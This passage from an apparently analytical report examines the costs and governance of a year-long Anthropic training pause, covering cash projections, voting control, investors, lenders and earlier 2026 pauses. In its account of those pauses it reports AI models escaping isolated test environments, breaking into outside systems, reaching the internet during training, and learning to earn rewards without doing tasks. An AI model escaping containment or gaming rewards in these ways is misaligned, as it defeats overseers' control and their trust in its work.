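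| 3 months | 9 months | $224bn | $4.3bn | 18% |
| 6 months | 18 months | $166bn | $3.2bn | 55% |
| 12 months | 36 months | $5bn | $1.9bn | out of reach |

On these assumptions, Anthropic could afford a six-month pause but not a twelve-month one. It would still have $213 billion at the end of a twelve-month pause, but would then spend nearly all of it trying to catch up. In the autumn of 2029 it would have enough cash for about two weeks of bills.

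The table probably overstates the loss of customers, since they would be likely to leave more slowly as the gap closed, and Anthropic could win some back before it closed completely. If Anthropic worked twice as fast as its rivals, it would catch up 24 months after the start of a year-long pause, with $115 billion left and sales of $2.7 billion a month. It would still have to more than double its sales every year after that. Anthropic has grown much faster than that before, but it was then a market leader with the money to buy whatever computing it could find.

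The bills could also be higher. Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts without a fixed price, and EconoTimes reports that the company's stated total excludes these payments. They probably include the later TPU purchases. If $50 billion of them fell due before the end of 2030, flat sales would no longer fund the company until then, and its cash would run out about nine months earlier.

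The end of 2030 is the tightest point only under Anthropic's current contracts. After that, its commitments fall to an average of about $30 billion a year, so it could recover if it reached 2031 with a working business. Without a pause, though, Anthropic will probably sign more contracts by then.

A later pause would not necessarily be harder to pay for. If Anthropic paused for a year in 2029, after its sales had doubled to the break-even level of $137 billion, it would use up $24 billion if sales then shrank by 3% a month, or $63 billion if they shrank by 10%. Pausing now would cost about the same. The risk is that sales fall short of the break-even level while the bills come due on schedule, so that Anthropic is already losing money when the pause begins.

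### What would change the result

Over one year, the loss of customers has the largest effect on how much cash Anthropic uses. Raising *d* from 3% to 10% adds $19 billion. Starting sales have the next largest effect. If Anthropic began with $6.7 billion a month, as Sacra's October estimate implies, it would use about $24 billion in the 3% case instead of $35 billion. A 10% change in the computing bill changes the total by $7 billion, and a 10% change in other costs changes it by $2 billion.

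Over several years, computing is the most important cost, so Anthropic could improve its chances of survival more by persuading suppliers to postpone payments than by cutting staff or marketing. If suppliers deferred a quarter of the payments due between October 2027 and the end of 2030 to later years, Anthropic would keep about $95 billion for longer.

The model leaves out several things that would help Anthropic. At 3% interest, an average cash balance of $230 billion would earn almost $7 billion a year. The model also keeps marketplace fees fixed, but they would fall along with sales. Anthropic could borrow from its credit line or cut prices to keep customers, although lower prices would reduce revenue too.

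Other factors that the model omits would leave Anthropic with less usable cash. It leaves out legal costs and all taxes, including any that Anthropic paid in cash on employees' stock when it listed. It treats the whole $248 billion as available, although Anthropic has put some cash into a restricted account for Broadcom. It also ignores the possibility that a sharp fall in sales would make suppliers demand more security, which could leave Anthropic short of usable cash well before its balance reached zero.

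## Could investors, lenders or shareholders prevent a pause?

No outside investor, lender or supplier appears to have the right to make Anthropic train or sell a model. Some could make a pause more expensive by withholding money or computing capacity that Anthropic would want when it started again. The board of directors holds the power to forbid a pause, and Anthropic's founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose the whole board.

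### Who has the votes

Anthropic sold the public Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Amazon, Google and the suppliers that bought shares privately in November hold Class N shares, which carry the same claim on profits but no vote except where the law requires one. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two more classes of one share each. The founders own one through a joint company, and it carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The trust owns the other, which lets it elect most of the directors. Employees also have a special class, with a vote on a few narrow matters.

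The founders also own about 1.67 billion Class A shares. If nearly all shares not known to be Class N are Class A, there are about 8.5 billion Class A shares, and the votes divide roughly as follows.

| Holder | Share of the general vote | Directors it elects |
|---|---|---|
| Founders, through their special share | 50.1% | 3 of 7 |
| Founders, through their Class A shares | about 10% | none |
| Buyers in the public offering | about 7% | none |
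| Other Class A holders | about a third | none |
| Amazon and Google | none | none |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | none | 4 of 7 |

If every other voting shareholder opposed the founders, the founders would still win by about 60% to 40%. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, under agreements the charities cannot revoke (Rijo). Selling more Class A shares would not reduce the founders' 50.1%. Anthropic warned buyers in its prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

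Shareholders would not normally vote on a pause. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, directors run the company, while shareholders elect directors and approve certain large transactions such as mergers. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so to stop a pause they would have to appoint directors willing to overrule Amodei. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) is the source for the seat numbers in the table.

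The trust may not currently control a majority of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported on October 7 that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant and that Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie. If both are still true, Amodei and two other directors could approve a pause even if all three directors chosen by the trust voted against it.

### What investors gave up in the listing

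Investors had more formal power while Anthropic was private. Holders of voting preferred shares elected one of the seven directors. According to loops, earlier versions of the company's charter required either that director or 61% of the board to approve some decisions. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a large enough majority of investors could also terminate the trust.

The founders now fill all three board seats that the trust does not. Mowshowitz thinks the new structure lets the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, investors have lost that power and employees have gained part of it.

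Public shareholders would have more influence if the founders disagreed. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote their special share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the votes of Class A holders. The founders hold only about a fifth of the Class A shares, so a dispute among them over a pause could let other shareholders decide who fills three board seats. The special share also lapses if the founders' joint company has fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. In both cases the trust would still elect the other four directors.

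### The caps on Amazon and Google

Anthropic's agreements limit Amazon to 12% of the company and Google to 14.99%, though each investor can waive its own cap (Zinner). Amazon already exceeds its cap if only issued shares are counted, with 14.6% of them. The most likely explanation is that the cap uses a broader share count. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares would be 12% of about 16 billion, which is close to the fully diluted count excluding Amazon's own unconverted notes.

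The caps limit how much of Anthropic each company can own, but they have little effect on voting power. Even if Amazon waived its cap and converted every note, it would have no say in choosing the board. Its shares would generally gain votes only if it sold them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon and Google sold everything they own to such buyers, the new owners would have about 15% of the general vote, and the founders could still outvote everyone else with their special share.

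Amazon has an unusual right as a lender to recover its remaining $6.2 billion of notes, when they fall due, by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. But Amazon could instead convert the notes into about 1.5 billion shares, which would be worth more than repayment unless the share price had fallen below about $4.

### What competition authorities found

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined both partnerships in 2024, when the stakes were much smaller. It can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's policy, a lower threshold than control. That November, it concluded that Google had not gained such influence over Anthropic.

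The authority had closed its Amazon case two months earlier because Anthropic's UK sales and the two companies' combined share of the UK market were too small for the merger rules to apply. The decision is therefore poor evidence that Amazon had no influence over Anthropic.

The US Federal Trade Commission published a staff report in January 2025 on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained rights to consultation, control and exclusivity, to varying degrees, and that the AI developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that this could make it harder for the developers to change suppliers, but did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. A right to consultation might give an investor early warning of a pause and a chance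 to argue against it, but not the power to veto it.

In March 2025 the US Justice Department dropped a proposal that would have made Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic.

Anthropic has since become much more closely tied to Amazon and Google through larger investments and long computing contracts. Its UK sales were once too small to bring the Amazon partnership under UK merger rules, but that has probably changed. If only 1% of Anthropic's sales in the first nine months of 2026 came from the UK, they would total about $332 million, well above the current threshold of £100 million. Amazon and Google still have no votes, so any influence they have gained comes mostly through contracts.

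### Google's and Amazon's conditional money

Google can delay part of its promised funding if Anthropic's revenue over the preceding twelve months falls short of a target. Reports put the conditional funding at $20 billion or $30 billion, and each figure is probably right for a different date.

Zinner describes $20 billion that was still available on June 30, while Rijo refers to $30 billion. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* counts $15 billion in the May funding round that cloud companies had previously promised. Amazon drew $5 billion of that from a $20 billion facility, so the other $10 billion presumably came from Google. That would have reduced Google's remaining commitment from $30 billion to $20 billion.

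| Date | What Google did | Conditional money left |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | Agreed to provide conditional funding | $30bn |
| May 2026 | Bought about $10bn of shares in the funding round | $20bn |
| November 2026 | Bought $10bn of shares alongside the listing | $10bn |

Google's total investment of $33 billion fits this account. Three purchases of $10 billion this year, including the unconditional one in the spring, leave about $3 billion for earlier years, which is roughly the amount press reports gave in 2025. The November purchase counts because the agreement cuts the available funding by up to $10 billion if Google buys shares alongside the listing (EconoTimes).

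Google and Amazon together would therefore have about $25 billion left to provide, down from $35 billion in October. Anthropic can request Google's part until December 2030.

#### How a pause could delay Google's money

A pause would be slow to affect performance against a target based on the preceding twelve months, because recent strong months would replace much weaker ones from a year earlier. The table below extends the cash model used for the costs of a pause, assuming that training stops on September 30, 2026 and sales shrink by 3% or 10% a month.

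| Months into the pause | Previous 12 months' sales, 3% monthly decline | Previous 12 months' sales, 10% monthly decline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $35bn | $35bn |
| 3 | $49bn | $47bn |
| 6 | $59bn | $52bn |
| 9 | $60bn | $48bn |
| 12 | $55bn | $36bn |

Even if customers left quickly, Anthropic's sales over the previous twelve months would be slightly higher a year into a pause than at its start. A fixed sales target near today's level would therefore not cut off funding during that year.

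But Google probably asked for targets that require growth. Anthropic has not published them and has told investors only that it has exceeded them so far. Cape Fear Advisors projected two growth paths, and the slower one puts Anthropic's sales at about $82 billion for September 2027. If that were the target and sales fell 3% a month, Anthropic would miss it by about a third, and Google could then defer the money.

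Anthropic's access to Google's money also depends on conditions in some of its computing agreements with other companies. If Anthropic cancelled those agreements to save money during a pause, it might therefore lose some of that funding.

#### How a pause could delay Amazon's money

Amazon's remaining $15 billion becomes available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under their commercial agreements. A fall in Claude's sales would not in itself affect these payments. A training pause could delay them if Anthropic took new capacity from Amazon more slowly. Anthropic could avoid this delay by continuing to take the capacity and using it to serve customers.

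Anthropic has not published the exact milestones. If they are based on capacity that Amazon has delivered, Anthropic could reach them with many of the chips idle. If they are based on capacity that Anthropic has used or ordered, a pause would be more likely to delay the money.

Losing all $25 billion would have a modest effect at first. It is about a tenth of the $248 billion that Anthropic had at the start of the model, and none of the estimates for a one-year pause relied on it. The loss would matter more in 2029, when Anthropic could be nearly out of cash if it were still trying to catch up, but even then the money would cover only about two months of its projected bills.

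### When lenders would gain power

Anthropic has a revolving credit line, under which banks promise to lend up to a limit and the company borrows and repays as it needs to. In August, the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic credit line could exceed $10 billion ahead of IPO* reported that the line was likely to exceed its target of roughly $10 billion. By the end of September, Anthropic could borrow $14.8 billion.

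Under credit agreements of this kind, a borrower usually defaults if it misses a payment, becomes insolvent or defaults on another large debt. Many agreements also require the borrower to keep a minimum amount of cash or stay below a certain level of debt. Stopping a training run would not normally break any of these terms, and Anthropic could keep paying interest while it paused.

Banks could still become less willing to lend. Some agreements let them refuse a new loan if the borrower's business has seriously deteriorated, and a year of falling sales might give them grounds. If they withdrew the whole credit line, Anthropic would lose about 6% of the cash and credit available at the start of the model. Anthropic would be unwise to rely on that credit to pay for a long pause, because banks might withdraw it when the company needed it.

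Lenders would have far more power if Anthropic started missing payments, because one default could lead to others. Banks might then waive a default only if Anthropic resumed selling a model or cut its research spending. They could not legally order a release, but Anthropic could go bankrupt if it refused their terms. In the cash model, this danger arises only in 2029 or later.

### Suppliers that also compete with Claude

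Amazon, Google and SpaceXAI control computing capacity that Anthropic needs, and all three develop their own models. They could refuse to sell Anthropic more capacity, or charge more for it. That threat would be fairly weak during a training pause, because Anthropic would need fewer chips, but it would become more serious when training resumed and the company had to compete for capacity again.

SpaceXAI could also end its contracts. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Elon Musk as writing in May that "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." SpaceX then charged $1.25 billion a month, and either company could have left by early November. Under the newer terms, SpaceXAI could not cut Anthropic off before early April.

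If Anthropic paused training, it might even benefit from SpaceXAI ending their contract, because it would stop paying for chips it might not need. Losing the chips would do more harm if Anthropic had only held back a release and its researchers were still using them.

The cloud companies could also affect Anthropic's sales. Their marketplaces handled 11% of its revenue in 2023 and about 44% in the first nine months of 2026. At the third quarter's pace, that 44% is roughly $2.5 billion a month. If the cloud companies persuaded a tenth of those buyers to choose another company's model during a pause, Anthropic would lose about $250 million a month.

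This could happen without Amazon or Google acting against Anthropic, because their salespeople could recommend newer models, including Amazon's and Google's own. Both companies' stakes in Anthropic give them a reason not to push it into serious trouble, but they also compete with it and might welcome a short pause.

### The share price and the staff

At many listed companies, managers can lose their jobs if the share price is low. Activist investors buy shares and campaign for new directors, or another company offers to buy the whole business. At Anthropic, such a campaign or takeover would fail unless the founders supported it or were divided over it. Lichtenberg notes that large investors have fought unequal voting rights for years but still buy shares in companies that have them. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock.

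Shareholders who disliked a pause could sell their shares, which could lower the price. Anthropic could wait a long time before selling more shares itself, so a lower price would affect it mainly through its employees' stock pay.

Employees could resist a pause more effectively than outside shareholders could. Anthropic cannot train or maintain its models without them, and many have a large part of their wealth in its shares. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, employees were waiting for a share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and the board brought him back within five days.

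That dispute was about a chief executive, and Anthropic's staff might well support a pause for safety. But they might be less patient if it lasted a year and their options became worthless. If Mowshowitz is right about the employees' votes, employees could also overrule the trust if its directors imposed a pause they opposed, but only if the founders opposed it too and joined them.

### What shareholders could sue over

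A shareholder would find it hard to win a case that the directors had no right to give up so much profit, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by the company and with its public purpose. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this legal form allows a board to pursue all three at once.

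Delaware law protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no conflicting interest and chose something a person of sound judgment could approve. A carefully documented pause over a serious danger should meet that test. It would also be hard to accuse directors who own shares of enriching themselves through a decision that lowered the value of those shares.

Many shareholders could bring such a case, even if few would win. At a listed public benefit corporation, investors can sue over the balancing duty if together they own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the December 3 share price, $2 million buys about 16,700 Anthropic shares. Shareholders, but no one else, could also sue the board under the same duty for continuing when it should have paused.

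Lawsuits over disclosure are more likely. Buyers in the public offering could claim that the prospectus misled them about the chance or cost of a pause. Anthropic's defence would include the founders' letter to investors, in which, according to Vonk, the founders reserve the option to move more slowly for safety even if that puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic could also cite its November 2 warning that it might "imminently meet" its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research (Rijo). But if Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic played down how much it would give up for safety, the shareholders' lawyers could quote the reassuring passages.

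The rules on damages would limit claims over the prospectus. Buyers can claim only for losses below the $83 offering price, even if the shares later traded much higher. A 30% fall from the December 3 price would leave the shares at about $84, so there would be almost nothing to claim. If the price halved to about $60, the maximum claim would be about $23 a share, or $26 billion for the whole offering. Anthropic could reduce that by showing that something other than the misleading statement caused part of the fall.

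The suppliers that bought shares privately could not use this rule, because Anthropic did not register those shares with the SEC. Anyone who bought later at a higher price could sue under the general law against securities fraud, but would have to prove that the company had misled them deliberately or recklessly.

These cases usually take years and end in a payment, so they would not force Anthropic to resume training. But they do give the company a reason to tell investors promptly about any pause that matters to its business. Continuing to promise rapid growth after quietly stopping work on the next model would be much riskier than announcing the pause.

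## What happened when AI companies did give up time or revenue?

No leading AI company has stopped training for a year while its rivals carried on. The closest recent cases, all from 2026, mostly lasted days or weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training after their models broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic also withheld a model from the public, refused terms the Pentagon wanted, and suspended its two best models on government orders.

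| Case | What stopped | How long | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier training and some security tests | Several weeks | Anthropic |
| Mythos, April | Public release of a finished model | About nine weeks before a comparable public release | Anthropic |
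| Pentagon, February | Sales to the US government and some contractors | Courts partly blocked it in March | The government, after Anthropic refused its terms |
| Export controls, June | Anthropic's two strongest models | 19 days | The government |

Anthropic's sales grew quickly throughout this period, by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. But the company never had to spend a year selling an old Claude model against much better ones, which would be the expensive part of a long pause.

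### OpenAI's first stop

OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts that the models had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet, then let the jobs resume one at a time. On August 7 it decided that its next model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to count as a "Critical" risk under its own rules.

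OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, describes a further step, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for completing tasks.

Some work stopped for longer than two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run and many jobs involving Astra or cybersecurity were still on hold on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal," according to Forkast.

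OpenAI had delayed releases before. The newsletter mtslive, in *OpenAI paces the frontier*, notes that the company held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 and held GPT-4 for seven months. It calls August 2026 the first time OpenAI had announced limits on further training or on its own staff's use of a model. That isn't quite right, because OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) had already described a pause in staff access to another model in July.

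The decision appears to have rested with OpenAI's executives. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. The executives responsible for revenue therefore also decide on delays, much as at Anthropic.

#### What it cost

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure. It did estimate that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the models it watches. Unlike the pause, this expense is ongoing. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass it directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, so it presumably comes out of the company's margins.

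Customers don't seem to have minded much. By September 11, five weeks after OpenAI raised the alarm about Astra, the model was on sale. So many people were using it that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

OpenAI also appears to have gained on Anthropic in the same quarter, and Mowshowitz gives Astra as one reason for Anthropic's disappointing summer. But Astra must have been nearly finished when the pause began. A delay to training in August would mostly affect later models, so strong sales in September are weak evidence of what the delay cost.

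Pausing may have helped OpenAI keep employees. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused.

Investors' reaction is harder to judge. OpenAI has no public share price, and although it lowered its target for a listing, Anthropic's valuation was also falling short of expectations at the time.

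### OpenAI's second stop

On September 20, an AI agent in an OpenAI training run got onto the public internet and contacted a chatbot there, when it should have been searching a stored copy of the web. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* ("OpenAI Pauses Frontier Model Training Again", 2026).

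OpenAI stopped that run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dates the pause from September 20 to October 1.

This stop was broader than the one in August but shorter, and ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sells to developers kept running. The clearest direct loss was the training run. OpenAI decided not to restart it and planned a new one with more safeguards, so some of the computing it had already paid for was wasted.

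OpenAI used its models to look for other gaps in its defences. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 23, describes agents that escaped from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to contain them) and found new routes to the internet. OpenAI would have had good reason to find those weaknesses even if it cared only about its business, since another break-in could have led to lawsuits or a government ban.

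On November 30, OpenAI said the pause had hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI was arguing for common rules on all developers, so it had a reason to stress how much it had lost by stopping alone. The claim is still plausible, because an 11-day stop can delay a model by more than 11 days if researchers have to rebuild their systems before restarting.

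Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites in unexpected ways* that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge. Short stops may therefore become an ordinary part of developing AI.

Both of OpenAI's pauses interrupted training, and OpenAI chose them without any promise that its rivals would stop too. They resemble the first weeks of a lone pause quite closely, but they don't test the later months, when customers would have several better models to choose from and a company would have to decide whether to continue the pause without a date for resuming training.

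### What Anthropic stopped after its own incidents

Anthropic paused some training after its models broke into outside systems. OpenAI's disclosure in July had prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own security test runs, and it found three incidents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported another on August 4.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, lists what the company stopped:

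- Outside organisations' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, which later resumed under stricter rules.
- Anthropic's own tests of that kind, which it stopped only briefly.
- The riskier reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models, which it stopped for several weeks. An environment here is a set of tasks on which a model practises.

By the end of August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff could check them or install better monitoring.

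Some press accounts made the pause sound larger than Anthropic described. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic said it had paused only part of that training.

Anthropic was also slow to tell the public about its pause. On August 14 it argued that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page risk report. But it had paused its riskier training after the July incidents, and some of that training was probably still paused on August 14. In *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, Mills and Sabin (2026) contrast the August 14 statement with the later disclosure. Most of the pause was over by the time customers learned of it, so they had little chance to react.

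So for part of August, OpenAI and the other company had probably both stopped some of their riskier training at the same time, without any agreement to do so.

#### Earlier slowdowns

Anthropic had already given up some training time before the incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview because the model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. Anthropic spent $3.4 billion on computing in the first quarter, or about $38 million a day. The three lost days therefore cost at most about $113 million in computing, which assumes the run used every chip the company was paying for. The true figure must have been much lower.

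In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using, including broken tasks and tasks on which a model could cheat. This was a slowdown rather than a halt, because training could continue on the existing environments.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set conditions before returning to normal work, and most had done so by early summer. The case is useful because a company under commercial pressure might be expected to protect its product teams first.

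Sales more than doubled in the quarter when most of that work took place, so the freeze did not cause a crisis. A modest loss would be hard to see, though, because demand was rising so fast and new features often take months to affect sales. Anthropic may have gained from the freeze, since large companies are unlikely to trust Claude with their software if Anthropic cannot secure its own.

These episodes are evidence that Anthropic's managers will hold up both research and products when they think the problem is serious enough and expect to fix it soon, but none of them comes close to a year without training.

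### The limited release of Mythos

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos Preview to the public because of what the model could do in cyberattacks, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*. The model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic instead gave it to roughly 50 organisations, including large technology companies, so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools, and offered them up to $100 million of free use.

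The public waited about nine weeks for a comparable product, until Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 with filters that block prohibited hacking work. Anthropic continued to restrict Mythos 5, which runs without those filters, to selected partners.

Anthropic sold $11.6 billion of services in the second quarter, so its sales over those nine weeks were roughly $8 billion. If a public release of Mythos Preview would have raised sales by, for illustration, 10%, Anthropic gave up about $0.8 billion. But Anthropic was short of computing capacity and might have been unable to serve many more customers, especially with such a large model.

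Anthropic could also earn money from the partners. After using up their free allowance, they paid $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of its Opus models. The restricted release also drew a great deal of attention from big companies and governments, and saying that a model is too dangerous to sell widely makes it sound very capable.

The case looks more like holding back one model than pausing training. Anthropic kept selling its other models and developing new ones, and its own staff could use Mythos. It gave up some sales for a while but kept its technical lead. The decision is an encouraging sign that the company is willing to delay a release when it is ahead, but weaker evidence of what it would do if a rival had already released an equally good model.

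### The dispute with the Pentagon

In the Pentagon case, Anthropic gave up a customer rather than time. In July 2025 it won a defence contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human control.

Amodei publicly refused to drop the exceptions on February 26. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. The formal designation followed in early March and restricted defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

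Anthropic sued in March. Its executives said in court papers that one partner had switched to a competitor, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected sales, and that talks with financial companies over deals worth about $180 million had run into trouble. Krishna Rao, the finance chief, warned that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic was trying to persuade a judge that it was suffering serious harm, so these estimates are likely to be at the high end.

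On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation and the president's order. On April 8, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under another law while it considered the case. Anthropic was still exposed to some of the damage, so it listed the Pentagon among its risks in the prospectus it filed in October.

Anthropic's overall sales seemed barely affected. Run-rate revenue more than doubled between February and April. The two losses described in court come to $280 million, less than two days of sales at the third quarter's pace. Even a loss of $3 billion would be about 6% of what the company is on course to sell this year.

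The refusal may have won Anthropic some business too. Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States the day after Trump's order. Many downloads never turn into paid subscriptions, but the company got publicity it would otherwise have had to buy.

Anthropic had to accept a public fight with its own government, and its leaders could not have known in February that sales would grow so fast. The dispute is therefore the best evidence that they will sometimes put a principle ahead of a large contract. It is weaker evidence about a pause, because private customers could still buy the latest Claude and Anthropic's researchers could keep improving it. The company was protected by having a product that its other customers wanted more of every month, and a long pause would take that protection away.

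### Nineteen days without the best models

On June 12 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its two most powerful models. The suspension ended on July 1. Anthropic did not choose it and could not plan for it, so it was more like an accident than a pause, but it still provides some evidence about lost availability.

At the run rate it announced in May, Anthropic sold about $129 million of services a day, or $2.4 billion over 19 days. The earlier estimate for withdrawing the best model assumed that Anthropic would lose 80% of that model's income, after some users moved to a cheaper Claude. On the same assumption, the suspension would have cost:

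- about $0.4 billion if the suspended models normally brought in 20% of sales;
- about $0.8 billion if they brought in 40%.

Either loss would have been noticeable without threatening the company. The actual loss was probably smaller, because Fable 5 was only three days old and Anthropic could use the idle chips to serve people waiting for its other models. Anthropic still beat its sales forecast for the quarter by about $0.7 billion.

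Growth slowed around then. The run rate rose 57% between April and May, but only 38% over the longer period from May to the end of July. The suspension may have contributed, perhaps by making companies wary of depending on a supplier whose products could suddenly become unavailable. But Anthropic also had less popular models and a shortage of chips that summer, and we can't tell from these figures how much each factor mattered.

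A voluntary training pause would do less damage at first, because every existing model would stay on sale, but over a year it could easily do more as rivals' models pulled further ahead.

### When companies hurried instead

Competition also appears to make AI companies cut safety work short. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days for checks that had previously taken months.

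That same month OpenAI changed its rules so that it could "adjust" its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the company promised not to make such changes lightly. The rule allowed OpenAI to follow a careless rival but did not require it to, and in August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold even after Anthropic had publicly argued that it did not need to pause.

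Anthropic has had similar trouble. It admits that by spring 2026 it was creating training environments faster than its systems could check them. Staff sometimes dismissed warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic does not blame competition for this, but a company with less need to improve its models quickly could have created fewer environments and checked them more carefully.

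The training pauses in the summer of 2026 also came after something had gone wrong. Nolan quotes Roon, a popular AI commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, asking companies to act "proactively" next time. Companies can more easily justify stopping to shareholders after a public accident, because customers and regulators are already demanding a response. Anthropic would find it harder to justify a year-long pause over a danger that nobody outside the company had seen.

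Perhaps the closest case to a costly lone pause is Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety*, a 2023 essay, that it had trained the first version in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the best-known AI company. Anthropic did not release Claude until March 2023, and by January 2024 its run-rate revenue was only $87 million.

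OpenAI was also holding back GPT-4 for part of this period, but it had a weaker model to sell in the meantime, and ChatGPT made it famous. Anthropic had nothing on the market. Even if it had released Claude first, it might have struggled to match OpenAI, because it was a small company with far less money. Anthropic eventually recovered, but that took years, new investors and a series of better models. It would be in a much stronger position if it paused today than it was in 2022, with billions of dollars in sales and a well-known product. But it would also have to pay suppliers every month, and it had few such bills in 2022.

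## Does commercial pressure change the decision before any pause is called?

Most of the stops in 2026 followed an accident that outsiders could see. When only Anthropic's staff can see a danger, someone there has to judge it serious enough to justify a pause, and many of the people who would make that judgment own shares in the company.

Anthropic says its revenue pays for safety research and gives it influence among the companies developing the most advanced models. Critics think the money also affects how staff interpret test results, where they set thresholds and how much protection they consider enough. If the critics are right, Anthropic might never have to refuse a pause, because nobody there would conclude that a pause was needed.

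### Anthropic's case for growth

Anthropic argued in its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* that some dangers may appear only in very capable models, so safety researchers need access to such models. Training them costs billions of dollars, which the company has to earn or raise. Anthropic also argues that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave similar reasons for dropping its promise to pause. The company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement quoted by Firstpost. Jared Kaplan, an executive and one of the founders, saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

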